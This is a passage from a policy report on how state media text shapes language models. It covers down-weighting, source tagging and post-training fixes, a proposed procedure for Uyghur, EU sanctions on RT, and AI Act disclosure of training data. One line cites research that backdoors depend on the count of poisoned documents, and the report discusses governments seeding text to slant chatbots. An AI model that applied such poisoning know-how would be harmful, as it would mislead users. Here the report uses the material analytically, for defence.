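Down-weighting means that the model sees some documents less often than others during training. If state text makes up a share *s* of the corpus and the developer gives it a weight *w* relative to other text, its new share is

new share = *ws* / (*ws* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose a developer repeats most Uyghur pages five times, because the corpus is small, but uses pages from controlled outlets only once. Those pages then have a weight of 0.2, and their share falls from 10.4% to 2.3%. The model still trains on every page, so it doesn't lose any vocabulary.

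Neither Waight and colleagues nor *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested down-weighting, but the Llama 2 results suggest that halving a large amount of state text might hardly change a model's answers. The first 6,400 scripted passages raised the share of more favourable answers to almost 80%, so the next 57,600 could add only a little over 20 percentage points. The effect could differ when the text isn't at the end of training.

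FineWeb2's rehydration step could work against down-weighting, so a developer who uses it could exempt documents that match state wording.

### Adding other sources

A developer can also reduce the state's share by adding independent text, but halving the controlled outlets' share of the Uyghur corpus would require about 166,000 new pages from other sources, enough to double the corpus.

The supply of text may also depend on another government. According to State Media Monitor, Voice of America broadcast in 49 languages before March 2025 but only eight in October 2026. Radio Free Asia announced in February 2026 that it had resumed its Uyghur service.

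Mixing rival governments' media isn't a good substitute for independent reporting. In the retrieval experiment in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, mixing these sources made answers about disputed territories more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia. Training on the same mix might have a different effect.

Adding sources also leaves the amount of state text unchanged. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors they tested depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus. If political slant behaved the same way, adding sources would do little to reduce it.

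### Labelling the source

Source tagging keeps the text but adds a label to each document, such as "*Xinjiang Daily*, controlled by the Chinese government, 2021". This is meant to make the model associate the outlet's claims with the outlet instead of treating them as general knowledge. When the model answers a user, the developer leaves the label out or steers the model away from the kind of text that would have that label.

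*Safety Pretraining* provides the closest evidence on markers, but it combined them with other measures, and its result concerns harmful requests rather than political slant. A model still learns what the marked text contains. Chen and colleagues saw this as a flaw when the text contains weapons knowledge, but it could be an advantage for state media, because people need models that can explain a government's position.

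Tagging works only on text that the developer can identify. If the developer labels only official sites, the model will still learn the same phrases from unlabelled copies elsewhere, so the developer would also need to label documents that match state wording. The developer can't find those documents in languages that have no collection of government texts to compare them against.

### Correcting the answers

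A developer can leave the corpus unchanged and use post-training to teach the model to attribute political claims or describe disagreements. Some indirect evidence suggests this could help, since scripted news had less effect on Llama 2's Chinese answers when the model's instruction examples were also in Chinese.

Post-training also gives the company more influence over political answers. Waight and colleagues mention two cases in which companies' interventions caused controversy. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic, and Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historical inaccuracies.

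Another option is to have software translate each Chinese question into English and translate the model's English answer back into Chinese. This should remove most of the difference between Chinese and English answers, but it makes every answer depend on the English training data and the quality of the translation. English data also contains state media. In the comparison of Russian and Ukrainian outlets, the Russian broadcaster RT alone supplied 105,579 English articles.

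Waight and colleagues warn that forced translation or extensive fine-tuning could remove the difference between languages, which they call "just a visible symptom", without ending the state's influence. Suppose a model's answers about a government score 50 out of 100 for favourability in English and 70 in Chinese. If a company changes both scores to 60, the gap disappears, but the English answers have become more favourable. Outsiders would also lose one of their main ways of detecting the influence. A company that uses either method therefore needs to check the model's answers against the facts as well as compare them across languages.

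### The arguments for and against exclusion

The main argument for exclusion is that models repeat state messages without naming their source. A reader on Xinhua's site can see who published an article, but a student who asks a chatbot whether China is a democracy may get the article's claim with no attribution. Waight and colleagues call this laundering. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) and *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* (Blueprint for Free Speech) repeat the warning, but both summarise the same study and add no new test of it.

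State media can persuade people. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites a 19-country experiment by Mattingly and colleagues (2025), which found that Chinese state media convinced foreign audiences that the "China model" is superior. But Waight and colleagues didn't test whether such messages become more persuasive when a chatbot repeats them without a source.

Exclusion might also discourage governments from publishing text to influence models. If state articles reliably change chatbots' answers, governments have a reason to produce more of them. A company that announced it would exclude such articles would reduce that incentive, at least for articles on official sites.

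Excluding a list of official sites is a poor way to prevent the laundering of state-affiliated text, because it removes the pages whose source is clear and keeps the copies on other sites, which may no longer name their source.

Losing text is a strong objection in Uyghur or Khmer but a weak one in Russian, which would still have more than 690 million pages. Losing political knowledge matters in every language. A user may want to know why Moscow says that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, or whether a leaflet repeats an official slogan. O'Brien and colleagues designed their biology filter to keep a model ignorant of the filtered subject, but such ignorance would be a serious flaw in a model that journalists use to understand government statements.

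Exclusion also lets a few companies, many of them American, decide which countries' news outlets are used for training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* classifies all state-affiliated pages from Singapore, South Africa and Qatar as controlled, including those of Qatar's Al Jazeera. Dropping controlled outlets would remove 4.61 million English pages from Singapore and 3.75 million from South Africa, but none from Britain, Canada or Australia. State Media Monitor consults local experts and journalists for its ratings, so the imbalance may reflect real differences in press freedom. Even so, Zulu would lose 4.5% of its pages because of a decision that Zulu speakers probably had no part in making.

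Keeping everything isn't neutral either. Many independent publishers block crawlers, so an unfiltered corpus can favour governments that control their press, even if the AI company didn't intend it.

These arguments support treating political articles from controlled outlets differently from the rest of their output, but they don't justify excluding all state-affiliated media, especially in small languages.

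### The same test for every outlet

A fair rule would judge the BBC, Voice of America, Xinhua and a private newspaper alike by whether a government can decide what they publish. Neither public funding nor private ownership is enough to determine this. State Media Monitor has a category for private outlets that depend on government contracts or advertising and have compromised their editorial agendas as a result.

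US-funded outlets are a useful test of even-handedness because people have accused them of opposite biases. Cooper (2025), a media lecturer in New Zealand, notes that critics have long called Voice of America and Radio Free Asia a propaganda arm of US foreign policy. The Trump administration accused their parent agency of "radical propaganda" and of promoting anti-American ideas. Neither accusation shows who controls the outlets' reporting.

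Evidence of interference is more useful. State Media Monitor cites an NPR report from January 2026 that an executive had urged editors at Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. In a lawsuit filed that March and still pending, four of the broadcaster's journalists allege that managers suppressed coverage and required them to publish White House talking points almost word for word. A developer that would exclude a Chinese outlet on evidence like this should apply the same standard to Voice of America.

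The rating must also match the outlet and the year. The ratings in *State Run Media*, an earlier list of outlets by WorldStateMedia's lead author, Bryan Li, stop at 2024, so a blocklist based on it would have kept Voice of America's articles.

State Media Monitor's *Global Findings 2025* (2025) discusses Voice of America and Radio Free Asia together when it reports their parent agency's downgrade. But the database's current profile applies the "controlled" rating only to the agency's federal broadcasters and states that Radio Free Asia and the other separately incorporated networks need individual assessments. A developer who applies the agency's rating to Radio Free Asia's Uyghur articles therefore goes further than the database does.

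This test covers only government control, so it can miss other sources of bias. An independent outlet can serve its funder's interests by reporting mainly on other governments' failures, so a source tag should record who pays for an outlet as well as who controls it. Private owners can also impose their politics, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* points out that private companies dominate the American media. A developer concerned about political bias in general would need to measure it across the whole corpus.

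### A procedure for one language

A model can learn spelling and grammar from a state newspaper's recipes without learning politics from its editorials. The procedure proposed below uses that distinction, with Uyghur as the example. It is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Count the pages by outlet and year. WorldStateMedia has only about 30,000 Uyghur pages from state-affiliated outlets, so a small team could identify the main publishers. If a collection of government texts exists, search the rest of the corpus for matching passages.

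2. Apply the same test of government control to every major outlet, including private and unrated ones, and use the rating for the year of publication. Assess Radio Free Asia separately from Voice of America.

3. Sort the controlled outlets' pages by subject. This appears feasible, since *CHORUS Uyghur Dataset* (2026) used four language models to label the topic of Uyghur texts, some of them from *Xinjiang Daily*. University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes topic labels for 1.36 billion news articles. Neither project was designed to find propaganda, and governments sometimes mix political messages with entertainment, so Uyghur speakers should check samples of the supposedly non-political pages.

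4. Keep the non-political pages at normal weight. If a third of the controlled outlets' pages were political, dropping only those would cost about 3.5% of the Uyghur corpus instead of 10.4%.

5. Prepare a version of the corpus that includes the political pages once each, with source tags, and repeats other text more often. Spread these pages through pretraining instead of putting them at the end, and add independent reporting on the same subjects where it exists.

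6. Train small models on the full corpus, on the tagged version and on a version without the political pages. Compare their command of Uyghur using questions written by native speakers. Then ask them political questions in Uyghur, English and related languages, and have people who know the region check the answers for accuracy.

7. Drop the political pages if doing so makes the answers more accurate without weakening the model's Uyghur. If the tagged version does equally well, keep it, because it preserves more knowledge of what the government says. If the pages go, keep them in a separate collection that the chatbot can search and quote by name, alongside independent sources. The model can then tell a user what *Xinjiang Daily* reported without having learned to repeat it as fact.

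## Legal limits and disclosure duties

A developer could let a chatbot search a separate collection of state media articles and quote them by name. This may be a sensible way to handle *Xinjiang Daily*, but doing it with the Russian broadcaster RT could break EU law, even if training a model on the same articles does not. EU sanctions restrict who may pass RT's content to the public, and EU copyright law lets publishers refuse to have their text mined. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and readers might expect it to show how much of the data came from state media.

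### The ban on RT and other Russian outlets

The European Union prohibits "operators" from broadcasting any content by listed outlets, and from enabling, facilitating or otherwise contributing to its broadcast. The ban dates from March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It first covered RT and Sputnik, and the list has grown several times since. The European Union (2024) added Voice of Europe, RIA Novosti, *Izvestia* and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* in May 2024. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, reports eight more additions that took effect in April 2025 (*EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*). The measure responds to Russia's war, so it doesn't restrict Chinese state media such as Xinhua.

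In July 2026, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted "operator" very broadly, as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making banned content available or transmitting it to the public, whether or not they earn money from it and however little they post. *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) arose from the prosecution in Germany of three people accused of posting RT Germany's videos on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The blog was free to read and asked for donations, which came to about €60,000 in 16 months. The court rejected two defendants' argument that the ban applied only to businesses. The German court must decide whether the three are guilty. German law punishes violations with three months to five years in prison.

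The judgment doesn't mention AI. If its definition were applied to a developer, the main question would be whether the developer passes an outlet's content to the public.

Scraping RT's articles onto a private server and training a model on them probably doesn't count as broadcasting, because no audience receives the articles at that stage. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the ban defines broadcasting as transmitting or distributing any type of content to an audience by any means. A prosecutor could argue that training "contributes" to a later broadcast by the chatbot, but that argument is untested and would be weak if the model never reproduced the articles.

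Publishing a training corpus is riskier than keeping one private. FineWeb, which anyone can download, contains many of RT's English articles. Few people would read the news by downloading a corpus, but the CJEU refused to make the size of a broadcast a criterion. A European university that released a similar corpus would have to consider whether it was making RT's articles available to the public.

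Some Russian outlets are also subject to an asset freeze under a separate regulation with its own list. Nobody may make funds or economic resources available to them. A developer that paid one of these outlets to license its archive would violate the freeze even if it never showed an article to a user, so it has to check both lists before buying a licence.

The legal risk is greatest when a chatbot searches the web and reproduces a listed outlet's article in its answer. The Commission applies the ban to caching services and to search engines, which, like chatbots, answer one person at a time. Links may also create legal risk. In the Commission's view, showing content from an outlet whose assets are frozen can amount to giving it economic resources, even if the content is free, because visibility can bring in advertising money. Chatbots already send visitors to sanctioned Russian sites, so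 this reasoning could matter to AI companies if a court accepted it.

The Commission's answers on the ban allow media to use extracts to inform their audience objectively about what these outlets publish. A chatbot that quotes two sentences from RT, names the source and explains that other outlets dispute them resembles such reporting. But a company can't safely rely on this exception, because the CJEU held that the Commission's answers aren't legally binding. In the German case, the judges disregarded an answer that limited the ban to commercial or professional activity, since the regulation contains no such limit. The regulation has no explicit exception for extracts either, but a company could cite its preamble, which refers to freedom of expression.

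Blocking RT's own websites wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the ban applies to the outlet's content wherever it appears. In the German case, the videos allegedly appeared on the defendants' own blog. A chatbot could also break the ban by reproducing an RT article found on a site in the Pravda network. The Commission also applies the ban to new domains that listed outlets control or that are used to get around it. Its FAQ links to lists of such domains from several countries, including Lithuania and Austria, and a search team could start with those lists.

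As worded, the ban covers the outlets' content, not their opinions. A model that learned from RT to write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia would be slanted, but a sentence it composed itself would be hard to describe as content by RT. A long passage the model had memorised would be harder to defend. Neither the judgment nor the FAQ indicates how a court would treat close paraphrases, which fall between these two cases.

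An article's date matters less for sanctions compliance than for judging editorial independence. The sanctions prohibit broadcasting a listed outlet's content, so a developer needs the current list. A RIA Novosti article from 2019, before the ban, still counts as a listed outlet's content if a chatbot reproduces it today.

The regulation binds any company incorporated in an EU country, and the Commission applies it to such a company even when it sells to customers elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all name Irish companies as the providers of their models in the EU, so these rules can affect American developers too. This doesn't settle whether the ban also covers training that an American parent company carries out in the United States.

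### Refusing permission to mine text

An exception in EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible text for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Publishers often do so in robots.txt, a site's file of instructions for crawlers. These reservations have reduced the share of independent outlets in new crawls.

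The exception covers copying for analysis. It doesn't in itself allow a chatbot to print an article in its answer, and a company may need a licence to do that. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reflects this distinction by listing rights to display partners' content to users separately from access to non-public archives. It adds that OpenAI doesn't make such deals solely to access publicly available data.

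A reservation in robots.txt applies only to the site that posts it, not to copies of the text on other sites. If a Hausa newspaper blocks AI crawlers but an aggregator that reprints its articles does not, a crawler can obey both sites' instructions and still collect the articles. If deduplication then removes an older copy collected from the newspaper's own site, the developer also loses the record linking the article to the newspaper, and so to its refusal. The provenance records that help trace propaganda would also help developers find these refusals.

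Public datasets create a similar gap. A publisher may have blocked a company's crawler but not Common Crawl's, or may have blocked both only after Common Crawl had saved its pages. OpenAI reports that, where instructions for its crawler, GPTBot, are available, it applies them to public web datasets too. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, respects robots.txt "where appropriate". Anthropic also uses Common Crawl text, but the summary doesn't state whether the company removes pages from sites that block ClaudeBot.

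Google gives publishers a control called Google-Extended. According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), it governs both the training of Gemini models and "grounding", in which Gemini bases an answer on retrieved pages. This one setting covers two uses that a small-language publisher might want to separate. For example, a broadcaster might want a chatbot to cite its flood warnings without supplying free training text.

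### What the AI Act's summary asks for

Under the AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Companies must use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025).

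The form asks for a description of the "linguistic characteristics" of the training data, which a company can give in one sentence without percentages. The company reports the total amount of text only as a range, and the highest option is "more than 10 trillion tokens". It also indicates whether it has licensed data from rightsholders and for what kinds of media. The form has no field for the rightsholders' names, so a company could license a state broadcaster's entire archive and complete this part without naming the broadcaster.

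The most revealing field is the list of crawled websites. A company must name the top 10% of the domains it crawled, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The ranking depends on how much data the company collected from each domain, and small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5%, according to the news site PYMNTS. An outsider could compare the list with State Media Monitor's database to see which large state outlets the company had used.

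Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, points out that the rule's ranking could apply to each type of content separately or to all content together. The difference matters for small languages. An hour of video takes up far more storage than a written article, so if a company ranked all its sources together by file size, video sites could push text-only news sites off the list. Even a ranking of text alone would favour large languages. The biggest news site in Bemba might publish less text than each of thousands of minor English blogs, and so never appear on the list.

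The list also leaves out much of the web text that developers use. The form treats public datasets separately from a company's own crawling, so a company that got a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl can name only Common Crawl. It would help to know which crawls the company used, because the mix of state outlets in them changed so much between 2013 and 2025. But the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found that most companies don't specify which crawls they used (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

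These gaps partly reflect the summary's purpose. The AI Act's preamble describes the summary as a way to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, and calls for it to be broad rather than technically detailed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise explains how the summary will help rightsholders judge whether a company mined their text lawfully. A list of names can help a publisher find out whether its own site is in the corpus, but it doesn't show how much text came from each outlet, which someone concerned about state influence needs to know.

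### What the developers have published

Before these summaries appeared, the companies disclosed less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which covers the model's testing and safety, described the training data in only one sentence, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. That sentence lists public information, partners' information, and material from users, trainers and researchers, but doesn't mention languages. The Claude 4 system card listed similar sources, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records that Mistral, a French company, told its users it did not disclose information about its training datasets.

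The newer summaries are longer, but they contain little more about languages or websites. The grades in the last column come from *GPAI Training Transparency*, AI Accountability Lab's online tracker. The Meta row is based on Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

| Developer and model | Description of languages | Public datasets named | Websites crawled | Transparency / usefulness |
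|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Strong English coverage", with EU official languages and others | Common Crawl | Types of site, including government resources and "region-specific portals" | C+ / D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Seven examples: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton and Korean | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Types of site, such as technical documentation and reference works | C / D+ |
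| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | "Representative of the internet in general", including EU official languages | None | Educational, government, legal and research sites | C+ / C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Multiple languages, including EU official languages | None | A link to a page about Meta's crawlers | C / D+ |

Anthropic is the only one of the four to name individual languages other than English, but its examples don't show how much text each language has. It puts Korean, with tens of millions of speakers, in the same lower-volume group as Breton, which has far fewer. Google's answer, taken literally, means that the model's training text has roughly the same mix of languages as Common Crawl, which would be informative. Google probably doesn't mean it so precisely, since it also describes filtering the data for quality and safety, which would change the proportions.

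OpenAI states in its summary that it uses specialised models to generate synthetic data in areas where training data is scarce, including languages. It doesn't specify which languages or how much text, so a Hausa speaker can't tell whether the model learned Hausa mainly from text written by people or from text generated by another model.

OpenAI and Google mention government websites among their sources. The term could cover Canadian statutes, Chinese court rulings or a ministry's press releases. None of the four companies mentions state media, and none says whether it removes text from outlets under EU sanctions.

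Their accounts of filtering are similarly general. In response to the template's question about removing illegal content, OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. Anthropic mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filters for pornographic and violent material and for material that violates laws on child sexual abuse. None of these descriptions gives results by language. Two companies could describe their filters in the same words even if one caught far more of the harmful Swahili documents than the other. Most state propaganda is legal, so the template's question about illegal content does not cover it.

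Mistral has now also published summaries. The tracker gives the summary for Mistral Large 3 a C for both transparency and usefulness. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab noted that Mistral still didn't identify its crawlers, which makes them hard for publishers to block.

Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't seem to make much difference to these answers. Its commitments include respecting publishers' refusals of text mining. OpenAI and Anthropic report signing the code, and Meta reports that it has not. Meta still has to publish a summary because the AI Act requires one. Its answers are the shortest of the four, but the signatories don't name the websites they crawled either.

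### Working out the share of state media

To calculate how much of a language's training text comes from state media, an outsider would need two numbers:

state share = tokens from state-affiliated outlets in the language / all tokens in the language

The summaries don't disclose how much text is in each language or how much of it came from state outlets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If the total were exactly 10 trillion and Swahili made up 0.01% of it, the model would have trained on one billion tokens of Swahili. At 0.1%, it would have trained on ten billion. Even if an outsider learned that state outlets had supplied 50 million of those tokens, their share of the Swahili text could be 5% or 0.5%. The total may also be well above 10 trillion, which would make the share smaller at the same percentages of Swahili.

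A full list of domains would show which outlets a company had used, but not how much text came from each. If the company named its public datasets and their versions, outsiders could estimate the amounts by downloading the datasets and counting the outlets' pages, as WorldStateMedia did with FineWeb and FineWeb2. The estimate would still be rough, because companies filter public datasets again and repeat some documents more often than others.

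Some smaller developers already disclose more. SpeakLeash, the group behind the Polish model Bielik, said in an optional field that its data focuses on Polish and EU legal and administrative text and includes the Wikipedia editions in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. The entry gives no percentage, but Kashubian speakers can learn from it where some of the model's Kashubian comes from. Blankvoort and colleagues gave their highest scores to the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, whose developers filled in every field.

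The Commission could close most of this gap by adding a table to the template. For each language, a company would report the number of tokens after filtering and repetition, along with the largest domains and their shares. If a model had trained on two billion tokens of Khmer and one government news site had supplied 120 million of them, the public table would list that site at 6%. Ranking domains within each language would also keep sites in large languages from displacing those in small ones.

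Companies would probably object that this reveals trade secrets, and the Commission designed the template to balance confidentiality against the public's interest. But token counts by language reveal much less than a list of documents would. Naming the largest sources could also show propagandists which sites to imitate or infiltrate. Large news sites are easy to identify anyway, though, so the public would probably gain more from such a list than propagandists would.

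### Enforcement since August 2026

Approaching enforcement seems to have prompted companies to publish summaries. In January 2026, almost six months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found only four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google dates the first version of its Gemini 3 Pro summary to July 2026, although the model went on the EU market in November 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

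The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and has now found 80. At first, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer among them, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now appear too. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary and don't have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It describes that list as preliminary, and some of the models may be close enough to an earlier one to share its summary. Google, for instance, uses one summary for a family that runs from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A shared summary would not show any change in the mix of languages between versions. The lab found that even Google's summary for Gemma 4, a separate family, differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

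The summaries have grown in number more than in quality. The lab gave most of those it assessed in early August a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. It reported that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template includes an explicit request for them.

These grades have no legal force. Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on up to 242 points, using weights they chose themselves, and count optional fields as mandatory, so a company can lose marks without breaking the law. A high grade also doesn't necessarily mean that a summary contains much information. The image company Bria AI scored well partly because it trains only on licensed data, for which the template calls for very little information.

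The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, decides whether companies' summaries comply. It is investigating them, according to the lab's tracker, citing the news site Euractiv. Companies that don't comply risk fines. If the office accepts "region-specific portals" as an answer to a question about domain names, other developers will have little reason to name the newspapers and broadcasters they use.
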